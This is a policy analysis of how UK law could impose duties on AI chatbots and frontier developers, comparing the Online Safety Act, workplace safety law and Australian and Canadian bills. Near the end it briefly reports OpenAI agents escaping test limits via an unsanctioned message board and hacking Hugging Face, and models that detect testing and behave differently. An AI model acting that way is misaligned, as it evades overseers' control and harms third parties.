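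Ministers do not appear to have made regulations under either power by early December 2026. Under the Crime and Policing Act, they must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December unless they publish draft regulations first. The first regulations under the children's power are due later, within 12 months of a progress statement that the government published in June, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. But in September the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) promised a first set before the end of the year, to take effect in spring 2027, though its main subject is a ban on social media for under-16s. Even if ministers make regulations this month, at least eleven months will have passed since the Grok scandal without a new duty on standalone chatbots.

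### Whether to add chatbots to the Act at all

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons, thought that regulating chatbots under the Act would be a bigger task than the government realised. In the firm's *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, he argued that the Act's rules suit social media and search, so chatbots would probably need a separate set. Those rules would add to a law that he considered already too prescriptive and that critics still call inadequate. Fava preferred laws that state the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method, because they are quicker to pass and less likely to become outdated as technology changes.

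The wording of the duties supports this objection. A platform assessing its risks must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which makes sense for a video-sharing site but is hard to apply to a conversation between one person and a chatbot. Rei-Anderson concluded that regulating chatbots through the Act would require rethinking it more deeply, not just extending its scope. A chatbot's answers are unpredictable, and some cause harm without containing anything illegal. A site such as Hugging Face, where people download AI models, might have to examine every model it hosts. Companies might also respond to regulation by reading private conversations.

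The law firm Stephenson Harwood took the opposite view in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), welcoming the decision to bring chatbots into the existing system instead of treating them as novel tools outside it. There are practical reasons to agree. Ofcom already has investigators and a procedure for issuing fines, and it already regulates many of the companies. A separate chatbot law would need its own enforcement system, and a product such as Grok on X would fall under both laws.

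The new power permits either approach because it allows duties "corresponding or similar" to the existing ones. The best use would be a short duty on providers to prevent their services from generating illegal content, enforced by Ofcom but without the language about how content spreads. Fava's criticism of the Act's length would still have merit. But some of that length comes from defining companies by their products' features, which forces Parliament to write another definition whenever a new kind of product appears.

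### Four ways to define a frontier developer

A frontier AI law would apply earlier in the supply chain, to the company that trains the model, and it should not matter how the public reaches that model. A developer may sell access to other businesses, publish the model for anyone to download, or keep it for its own researchers, who could lose control of it before any customer has seen it. Even the broad new definition of an AI service would probably not cover a model kept in-house, because it is not an internet service.

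The most common test is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Engineers can estimate it with simple arithmetic. A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it:

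training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California's 2025 law sets its threshold ten times higher. A developer can work out how many calculations a model will need before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply.

A compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As companies build larger data centres, ordinary models cross it. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by June 2025, though hardly any existed when negotiators agreed it in December 2023. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens,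 which works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the EU's threshold. A month after V3 came out, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on it that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, in a little over two years, a model just above the EU's threshold could match one just above California's today.

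Someone therefore has to keep updating the threshold. The European Commission can do this by regulation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The Tony Blair Institute advises keeping such thresholds out of primary legislation, which would bring the UK closer to the EU's approach.

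Measured capability is closer to the risks the law is meant to address. Parliament could cover any developer whose model gives expert help with a biological weapon or carries out a long cyberattack unaided. But somebody must test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Results vary with the tools and instructions that testers give the model, and a company that wants to stay outside the law has a reason not to try hard to bring out its model's full abilities. Tests also become less useful as models learn to pass them, so experts would have to keep writing new ones. AISI could do that work, subject to a minister's approval, but its present voluntary access to models would not be enough.

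A capability test also requires Parliament to define "frontier". The government's working definition for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced of the day. A relative test like this keeps up with new models without being amended, and it stops covering developers once others overtake them. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after better models appear. If the aim is to prevent severe harm, the law should set a fixed threshold of danger, even though the number of developers above it will grow.

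A third approach is to decide coverage by a company's finances. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the largest AI developers as companies instead of regulating each model, with research spending as a possible trigger. Spending is easy to audit, and a company-wide test covers everything the company builds, including models it never releases. A spending test works less well if it counts only one training run. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final run at under $6 million, excluding earlier research, while California's vetoed 2024 bill would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Revenue is a worse guide than spending. California's current law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before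 it had anything to sell.

Spending thresholds become outdated as prices rise and computing gets cheaper, though more slowly than compute thresholds do. Ministers could adjust the spending thresholds by regulation. The thresholds would have to apply to a corporate group's total spending, or a developer could avoid them by dividing its costs between subsidiaries.

The fourth option is for a regulator to keep a list of the companies covered. The UK already does this in competition law. The Competition and Markets Authority can designate a technology company as having "strategic market status" for five years if it meets tests of turnover and market power. A list makes it clear which companies are covered, and the regulator can use its judgement. But the authority took nearly nine months to designate Google's search business in 2025, even though Google was an obvious candidate. A new AI developer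 could release several models in that time, before the regulator added it to the list. Companies can also challenge each decision in court.

Ofcom has less discretion over its register of the largest online services. It must list every service that meets thresholds set by ministers, which depend on user numbers and on features such as algorithms that recommend content. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged these thresholds in the High Court because it feared they would put the site in the same category as Facebook. It lost in August 2025, but the judge warned that the ruling did not permit Ofcom and ministers to impose rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia's work.

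The EU combines several of these methods. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, and it publishes a list of the models that qualify. The UK could improve on this by automatically covering any company whose group-wide spending on AI development exceeds a set amount. This would cover a company before it had trained a dangerous model and would not depend on its cooperation. The regulator would also need the power to add a smaller developer on AISI's advice, as DeepSeek's example suggests, and to remove one that had stopped building advanced models. AISI could give that advice reliably only if the law also let it test models without the developer's consent, because a small developer that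 expected to be added would have a strong reason to refuse.

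## Writing the duty: one general duty or many specific ones

Once drafters have defined the harms and companies a bill covers, they can give those companies one broad duty to keep people safe or several narrower duties that each deal with a particular danger. In 2019 ministers planned a single duty of care for online companies, an idea that came from workplace safety law, which has relied on broad duties for fifty years. The Online Safety Act instead contains many separate duties.

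### The workplace safety model

Before 1974, British safety law mostly dealt with one industry or hazard at a time. In 1972 the Robens committee, a government-appointed review, counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations, and concluded that there was too much law. Yet millions of people in workplaces such as schools and hospitals had little protection. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 introduced a few general duties that apply to almost every employer.

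Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees at work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 creates a similar duty towards other people the business puts at risk, such as customers and neighbours. Section 6 covers companies that design, make or supply equipment for use at work. Section 2 also names specific requirements, including safe machinery and proper training, but they do not limit the general duty. An employer therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that no rule covered a particular danger.

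"Reasonably practicable" is a stricter standard than an ordinary cost-benefit test. The leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), concerned a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. If an ordinary cost-benefit test would have a company spend up to £100,000 to avoid harm valued at £100,000, the gross disproportion test can require it to spend several times as much, especially when the danger is serious. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, does not accept a company's inability to afford a precaution as a reason for leaving it out.

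Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone was hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction for exposing the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease from its cooling system, even though prosecutors had not proved that anyone breathed in the bacteria. Once prosecutors show that a risk existed, section 40 requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

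The general duties have also applied to events that their drafters can hardly have foreseen. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under section 3 after officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

The 1974 Act combines general duties with many specific rules. Employers find much of the practical detail in approved codes of practice. Breaking a code is not a crime in itself, but in a prosecution the court will find the employer at fault on that point unless the employer shows that it met the duty in another way. Ministers also make binding regulations on particular hazards, such as asbestos, and inspectors can order an employer to fix a problem or stop work.

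Accidents at work killed about 650 employees in 1974 and now kill fewer than 150 workers a year. The Act can explain only part of that fall, because mining and heavy industry also declined.

### How Woods and Perrin adapted it

Lorna Woods and William Perrin compared a social network to a factory, because the owner designs the place, can see what goes wrong there and can change it. They proposed that a regulator make each company measure the harm on its service, publish a plan to reduce it, carry out the plan and measure again. A company would breach its duty if it failed to take reasonable steps, and a single harmful post would not prove a breach.

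The main dangers in a factory are things like machines and chemicals, while on a social network they are mostly other people and what they say. A law that requires a social network to reduce those dangers will therefore also affect speech.

Carnegie UK Trust, the charity that had published the original proposal, noticed that the government's 2021 draft Online Safety Bill contained no general duty. The charity's proposal, the White Paper and the 1974 Act had all started from a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The draft instead required "proportionate" steps, without making clear what they had to be proportionate to. The charity recommended restoring the general duty and keeping the specific duties under it.

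### What Parliament enacted

Ministers kept the separate duties. In the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the central duties on user-to-user services are in sections 9, 10 and 12, and search services have a similar set.

Section 9 requires a company to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content. The phrase comes from workplace safety regulations, and a company cannot meet this standard by filling in a form without examining its own service. The wording also deals with Carnegie UK Trust's complaint that the draft set no standard of quality for these assessments and so might have encouraged companies to avoid looking at their riskiest features.

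The company must carry out another assessment before it significantly changes the service. But it has three months after launching a new service to complete the first assessment, so the service can open to the public before the company has worked out how criminals might use it.

Section 10 requires "proportionate measures relating to the design or operation of the service". These measures have three aims:

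- to prevent people from encountering "priority illegal content", which means content connected with the crimes listed in the Act, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse
- to manage the risk of anyone using the service to commit or help commit those crimes
- to manage the risks of harm to individuals that the company identified in its assessment.

The section also requires systems "designed to" minimise how long priority illegal content stays up and to "swiftly take down" any illegal content the company learns about.

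The Online Safety Act's standard is more lenient than that of workplace law, under which a small employer cannot use lack of money as a defence, because what is proportionate depends partly on a company's size and capacity. The Act can therefore expect less of a small company even when its service is dangerous. It also has no equivalent of section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, so the burden of proof is on Ofcom to show that the company did too little.

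Section 12 requires a company to "mitigate and manage the risks of harm to children in different age groups". The company must also use systems designed to "prevent children of any age from encountering" the most harmful lawful material, which the Act defines as pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A service that allows such material must check users' ages. The requirement is less strict for other harmful content, such as bullying, from which companies must protect the age groups at risk.

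The largest services have further duties, some of which protect speech. For example, when deciding what to remove, they must take into account the importance of journalism and of content that contributes to democratic debate.

None of these provisions requires a company to keep its users safe in general. A company usually has no safety duty to deal with a danger to adults that involves neither illegal content nor a crime, even if it foresaw the danger and could have removed it cheaply.

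### What a general duty would add

A general duty would cover harm that comes from the design of a service rather than from any particular post. Carnegie UK Trust gave the example of a platform whose algorithm repeatedly sends someone posts about self-harm, even though no single post would be harmful enough to count under the draft Bill. It also described hundreds of Twitter users tagging a woman who had criticised Yorkshire Tea, after the company's witty reply to her became popular. Most of the messages were harmless individually, but together they overwhelmed her account.

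The final Act partly solved this problem. Its definition of harm from content includes harm from the way people spread it, such as by sending it to someone repeatedly. That helps children, but it helps adults only if the content is illegal or the messages amount to a crime, such as harassment.

Woods returned to the subject with Rys Farthing of the think tank Reset Australia in The Policymaker's *The dangers of pluralisation* (2024). They pointed out that the Act does not clearly cover "dark patterns", which are designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make. They also argued that a platform decides how its recommendation algorithm will work, and how many moderators to hire, before it knows what people will post. A single duty would make it consider safety at that point, whereas duties tied to types of content encourage it to wait and see what people post. This slightly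 understates section 9, which requires an assessment before any major redesign, but the three-month allowance for new services supports their point.

Jeremy Wright, who published the White Paper as Culture Secretary in 2019, defended the duty of care before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026. According to the uncorrected transcript, he said ministers had to choose between a list of dos and don'ts and an approach based on principles. He said Woods and Perrin persuaded him to choose principles, and he still thinks they were right because a list of rules for online platforms "becomes out of date almost as soon as you have finished writing it".

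The committee had asked Wright about an Ofcom report which found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties came into force. He replied that harms were multiplying, so unchanged exposure did not necessarily mean failure. He also said that the Act allowed Ofcom to do more than it was prepared to do. He may be right that harms are multiplying, but nobody knows how much harmful content children would have seen without the Act.

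Wright's argument is about how closely the law should specify what companies do, and it does not settle how closely the law should specify the harms they must prevent. The Act he was defending is fairly flexible about methods, but it has no single general duty, and its main duties depend on lists of crimes and types of content. These lists can also become outdated, though probably more slowly than a list of technical measures would.

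At the same hearing, Woods defended the duty of care. A company controls the design of its service, and that design influences what people see and do there, so she thinks it is legitimate to make the company responsible for the results. She did not want Parliament to replace the Act now, because companies would have less reason to comply with the present rules while they waited for new ones.

### Why specific duties appeal to governments

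Companies need to know what the law requires of them, particularly when a breach can cost them 10% of their worldwide revenue. An employer can usually tell that a broken arm is an injury, but people disagree about whether an angry political post harms anyone. Because of that uncertainty, critics warned during the "legal but harmful" dispute that companies would remove too much content.

Human rights law adds to this concern, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets the state restrict expression only through laws clear enough for people to foresee their consequences. Graham Smith, an internet lawyer, argued in 2018 that offline safety duties generally deal with physical injury, which people can identify objectively, and do not make a building's owner responsible for what visitors say to one another. Listing the relevant crimes in a statute avoids much of this difficulty,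 because Parliament has already decided that those acts are wrong.

A broad duty also gives companies a lot of power. Digital Rights Watch's *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026) supported a duty of care in Australia but warned that such a duty would rely even more on large, often monopolistic, technology companies to decide what is safe and appropriate. Supporters of a general duty, who tend to present it as a way to control these companies, need to answer this objection. A regulator could review the companies' decisions, but it would then itself be judging lawful speech.

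Specific duties are also easier to enforce. Woods told the Lords committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on matters the Act mentions explicitly, such as taking down illegal content and checking users' ages. She had assumed that the regulator would go further without explicit instructions, and admitted that her assumptions "perhaps proved unfounded". If Ofcom hesitates to go beyond the details in the Act, a law with fewer details might have given it even less confidence to act.

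But specific duties do not always provide certainty. Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee on the draft Bill, told peers that Ofcom had misread section 10. He said Ofcom had denied in written evidence that platforms must proactively scan for illegal content, but he believes Parliament intended them to look for it rather than wait for complaints.

The wording gives Collins a good argument. If companies only had to act after someone complained, the duty to prevent people from encountering content would add little to the separate duty to "swiftly take down" that content. Ofcom can reply that the measures only have to be proportionate, and that scanning everything may not be, though its code does recommend that some services check uploads against databases of known child abuse images. Parliament's long and detailed section still left room for disagreement over one of the most important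 things it might require.

### Australia's broad duty and its list of harms

Australia set out to avoid the UK's approach. An independent review of its online safety law, led by Delia Rickard, recommended a "singular and overarching duty of care", and the government accepted this in April 2026. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* explained that the duty would concern systems and processes. Companies would not be liable for individual instances of harmful content, though frequent failures could be evidence of a breach. The government also supported in principle a recommendation that, unlike in the UK, following a code should not guarantee compliance.

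The 8 September 2026 draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* put the duty in one sentence. Anyone responsible for an online service had to ensure "so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". The draft took its definition of "reasonably practicable" almost word for word from Australia's workplace safety law, including the test of gross disproportion, but added privacy as a factor to weigh. A company could therefore reject a safety measure that intruded on users' privacy far more than the risk justified. This was a sensible change, because a service might otherwise feel obliged to read people's messages.

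The definition of "a safe online environment" made the duty much narrower. For adults, it meant protection from "seriously harmful material and conduct", which the draft defined in 12 categories, including child sexual abuse, death threats and encouragement of terrorism. For children, it also meant protection from other content, such as pornography and bullying, and from harmful design features. Ministers could add to the lists by regulation.

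Michael Davis, a research fellow at the University of Technology Sydney, thought these lists undermined the general duty (UTS, 2026). He warned that a duty to protect people from listed material would encourage platforms to keep focusing on takedowns. The duty also did not protect adults from harmful design features, although those were supposed to be the reason for regulating systems. He accepted that other parts of the draft were broader, since they required companies to assess "all reasonably foreseeable risks" and take effective measures in response. This could in theory cover almost anything, but he doubted it would in practice.

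The public had about two weeks to comment before the consultation closed on 22 September, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). The strongest political opposition concerned the minister's power to add harms. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party of Australia objected that the draft left the Communications Minister with too much power and did too little to protect free speech and journalism. UK ministers had faced similar objections over "legal but harmful" content.

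The Australian government backed down on this. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) explains that the revised Bill removed the power, so only Parliament can now extend the lists. The revision also excluded some material from the duty, including journalism, academic research, films and public health information. As in the UK Act, the list of content harmful to children kept an open category for anything else that may cause them serious harm.

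The central duty also changed. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the version that passed the Senate as requiring services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". Courts have interpreted "reasonably practicable" in workplace cases for decades, but they will have less guidance on "appropriate action". The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined whether the standard was clear enough and how companies should take account of privacy and cost.

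The Bill passed on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and in return agreed to a maximum fine of 5% of global revenue. The law covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media, so it avoids some of the gaps in the UK's definitions. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, complained that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and large fines would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

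The Greens also secured a right for individuals to sue platforms. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes the legal academic Tina Popa, who thinks regulators' fines may not be enough to change how the largest companies behave. The Online Safety Act gives users no such right, and the 1974 Act does not let workers sue for breach of its general duties, though they can still sue for negligence. In Australia, many claimants will be able to ask judges what a safe online environment requires. Their cases may settle the meaning sooner and compensate people who have suffered harm, but companies will face more uncertainty until the courts have decided some of them.

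The draft gave companies 12 months after Royal Assent to prepare. If the final version does the same, the duty will not apply until late 2027, so there is no evidence yet from Australia that a general duty works better online.

### Canada's bill

Canada is at an earlier stage; its government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The formal title in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) refers to two new laws, a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act. The bill would also require social media platforms to block children under 16, according to CP24's *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026).

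An earlier attempt, the Online Harms Act of 2024, would have given platforms a broadly worded duty to "act responsibly" by taking adequate measures against a closed list of seven kinds of harmful content. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

Collins told the Lords committee about a provision in Canada's new bill that expressly states platforms have no obligation to scan proactively for content. He disagrees with that policy, but the drafters have at least answered the question that he and Ofcom are still arguing about. Companies and users can read the bill and know what it requires, and MPs who dislike the policy can try to change it.

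Canada also differs from Australia over who should enforce the rules. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes the bill as using public regulation to prevent harm, so that parents do not have to sue technology companies after their children have suffered. The culture minister, Marc Miller, defended the bill before the House of Commons heritage committee in late November, and the committee was still considering it on 5 December. *‘Waiting too long’* (Griffin, 2026) reported before the second reading debate that young Canadians were among those who wanted MPs to strengthen it. Its wording may therefore change.

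### Choosing between them

A law can combine a general safety duty with specific ones, as the 1974 Act does and as Carnegie UK Trust suggested for the Online Safety Bill. The better approach is to put the general duty first, limit it to harms that Parliament has named, and then add specific duties as minimum requirements. The law should state, as section 2 of the 1974 Act does, that the specific duties do not limit the general one. Otherwise a company that has met only the specific duties can argue that it has done everything Parliament required.

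The named harms should be outcomes, such as death, serious injury or large-scale fraud, wherever possible. Australia wrote a broad duty but defined safety mainly through types of material, so Davis expects companies to concentrate on removing content. A duty to prevent outcomes lets the regulator examine any part of a company's design that might cause them. Outcomes are easier to name in a law about physical danger than in one about speech, where the outcome is often distress and people disagree about how much of it the law should prevent.

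The standard matters as much as the scope. "Reasonably practicable" has two advantages over "proportionate" as the Online Safety Act uses it. Courts have already interpreted it, and a company cannot use its small size or lack of money as an excuse. It suits severe harms best, because few people would accept a risk of mass casualties just because the company responsible could not afford to prevent it. For minor harms, it could impose costs that drive small services out of business. A bill that covers both kinds of harm would need a different standard for each, which is another reason to keep its scope narrow.

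If drafters can foresee a dispute about what the duty requires, they should settle it in the statute. Parliament could have stated in section 10 whether platforms must search for illegal content, and with what exceptions for private messages. The debate would have been difficult, but Ofcom and the companies would not still be arguing about this three years after the Act became law.

A legislature can allow for the vagueness of a general duty when it sets penalties. British safety inspectors can tell an employer exactly what to fix, and the Australian draft let the regulator direct a company to take specified action, with a separate penalty for refusing. A legislature worried about fairness could reserve the heaviest fines for companies that ignore such an order, break a specific rule or take a risk they know is serious. A company acting in good faith would usually have a chance to correct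 its mistake, and the regulator could still deal with a danger that nobody had listed.

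## Whether a duty of care can be placed on AI developers

Parliament can impose a duty of care on anyone, but the duty is useful only if a regulator or court can decide whether a developer has broken it. They would have to establish who owed the duty and to whom, which harms it covered, whether the developer could have foreseen and prevented the harm, and what a reasonable company would have done. Some of these questions are easier to answer for AI developers than for social networks, but others have no good answer yet.

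MPs have asked for something like a duty of care on AI developers since at least March 2025, when one proposed that developers of generative AI should have to assess and reduce the risk of their models contributing to illegal activity. The Online Safety Act already requires much the same of platforms. In reply, a minister said the government remained committed to "targeted rules" for companies developing the most powerful models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

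### Who owes the duty, and to whom

Several companies may be involved when an AI model harms someone. For example, a developer trains the model, a software firm builds a recruitment tool on it, and an employer uses the tool to reject applicants. Ministers have preferred to regulate the organisation using the AI, in this case the employer. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that several regulations already apply to AI "at the point of use", in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out that AISI's testing before release had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The Joint Committee on Human Rights would give responsibility to whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which will often be the developer.

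The ministers' approach works for the recruitment tool, because the employer decides how much to rely on it and the developer may not know the tool exists. It does not work when someone uses a model to plan an attack, because that person will ignore any regulator. For the most severe harms, the developer may be the only law-abiding company involved.

People harmed by an AI model may have no connection with its developer. In Donoghue v Stevenson (1932), the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer could owe a duty to a woman who said its ginger beer had made her ill, even though a friend had bought the bottle. Someone killed by a weapon that a model helped to design is much further from the developer than she was from the manufacturer, and a judge might find the link too remote. A statute can avoid that argument by protecting anyone in the UK whom the developer's work puts at risk, and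 by letting a regulator enforce the duty.

Existing consumer law would not help such a victim much. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective goods without proof of negligence, but it probably does not cover software that people use over the internet. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. A British victim would usually have to prove negligence against a company that holds nearly all the evidence.

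A duty of care is easier to apply to deaths, injuries and large financial losses than to many of the harms the Online Safety Act covers, because the model's role is easier to establish. Investigators can often work out whether a model helped an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, but they would find it much harder to say whether months of conversation with a chatbot had made someone's depression worse.

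### What a developer can foresee

To be liable in negligence, a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that happened, but need not have been able to foresee exactly how it would happen. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office responsible because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, even if nobody would have predicted an explosion.

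By that test, developers can already foresee most of the severe harms that an AI bill might list. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Hill Dickinson's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a law firm's summary of an international scientific review, reports that some models match or exceed experts at troubleshooting virology experiments and that criminals can buy ready-made AI attack tools on underground marketplaces. A developer would find it hard to persuade a court that it had not foreseen such misuse.

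Predicting what a particular model will be able to do is harder. Developers cannot fully know a model's abilities before training it, and tests afterwards can miss some of them. Hill Dickinson added that some systems can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a reassuring result may mean little.

The duty should cover any danger that competent testing would have revealed. If it covered only the dangers a developer knew about, companies would have a reason to test as little as possible. The duty should also continue after release, when the developer learns how people are using the model.

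### What a developer controls

Woods argued that a platform company should be responsible for a design it controls. This argument applies more strongly to AI developers, because they train the model that generates the text, while platforms arrange and promote what their users write.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists five practices developers can use to address extreme misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training text and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can test the model before release and use the results to decide on what terms to release it. Once the model is in use, the developer can monitor what people ask for and restrict who has access. A court could ask whether a developer had used each of these practices, and how well.

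The law does not usually hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, but there are exceptions. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp and damaged a yacht while their supervisors slept. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because its officers controlled the offenders and should have expected them to try to escape.

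A developer that runs its model on its own computers also has some control over its users, since it can study their requests and close their accounts. But it often cannot tell what they intend, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw. Under a fair duty, a breach would therefore depend on the developer's system for catching misuse, and a crime that gets through would not automatically count as one. It would also depend on how much the model contributed, since a model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little to the danger.

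Some harm happens before a model has any outside users. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board and then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

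A duty that begins when a product goes on sale would not cover the Hugging Face attack. Workplace safety law is a better template because it applies to how a company conducts its business, including the risks to people outside the company. This wider duty is becoming more important as developers do more with unreleased models. According to the transcript Byrne published, AISI warned the Prime Minister on 29 November that developers have begun using AI to help build new models and that this seems to be speeding up their work.

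A duty of care is hardest to apply when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies, monitor how people use them or shut anyone out. People can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals with some further training. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained without text relevant to biological threats resisted prolonged attempts to train them on it later, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

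The developer's last effective decision about an open model is whether to publish its weights, so the duty has to apply to that decision. For a model that could help to cause mass deaths, the duty might amount to a ban on publication. Supporters of open models have good reasons to object, because publication lets independent researchers study a model and small companies build on it without depending on a few suppliers. They can also point out that Chinese developers, whom British law would struggle to reach, are releasing more and more open models, so a British duty would restrain the companies that obey it while similar models remained available from others. That weakens the case for restricting a model when anyone can already download an equivalent, but it does not justify being the first to publish a more dangerous one.

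### The price of an unlikely disaster

A court applying the workplace standard would ask whether a safeguard's cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. For AI disasters, the answer depends on how likely the disaster was, which nobody knows.

Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster costing £10 billion. The expected loss each year is the cost multiplied by the annual probability. There is no fixed multiplier for gross disproportion, but the Health and Safety Executive suggested a factor of ten for high risks to the public at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. With that factor, the most a developer would have to spend each year to remove the risk would be:

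| Annual probability | Expected annual loss | Required spending, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £1 million | £10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | £10 million | £100 million |
| 1 in 100 | £100 million | £1 billion |

If a safeguard that removed the risk cost £50 million a year, the law would require it only if the probability was at least one in 2,000. Experts could honestly give the court estimates far above or below that. In her briefing for MPs, Rough noted continuing disagreement about what the risks from AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

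Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026). This record does not settle the matter, because part of the rise may come from better reporting and a count of smaller incidents does not give the probability of a disaster.

The four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release are also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in ten every year, four years without one would still be more likely than not. Ruling out an annual chance of one in a hundred with 95% confidence would take nearly 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to study, but they can estimate the chance of a serious accident by combining the known failure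 rates of parts such as pumps and valves. AI models have no parts with failure rates of that kind.

However, a court should not treat an unknown probability as zero. If it thought the most pessimistic estimate in the table had a one in 20 chance of being right, the expected loss from that possibility alone would be £5 million a year, and a factor of ten would justify the £50 million safeguard. But judges normally ask which side has proved its case, so the burden of proof may decide the result. On the same evidence, the developer would probably lose under the workplace rule, where it would have to show that the safeguard was not reasonably practicable, but would probably win under the Online Safety Act's approach, where the regulator would have to show that the developer had done too little.

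### When nobody has an adequate safeguard

Courts often judge what is reasonable by looking at what similar companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the AI developers that recently signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, a set of shared promises drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A signatory that ignored its promises would be in a weak position in court, but a judge could not determine from a commitment to "a human-centred approach" which tests a company should have run.

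Common practice can also be too low a standard. In the American T. J. Hooper case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios, even though radios were cheap and worked. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. For some AI risks, however, a judge could find the industry's precautions inadequate without being able to name better ones.

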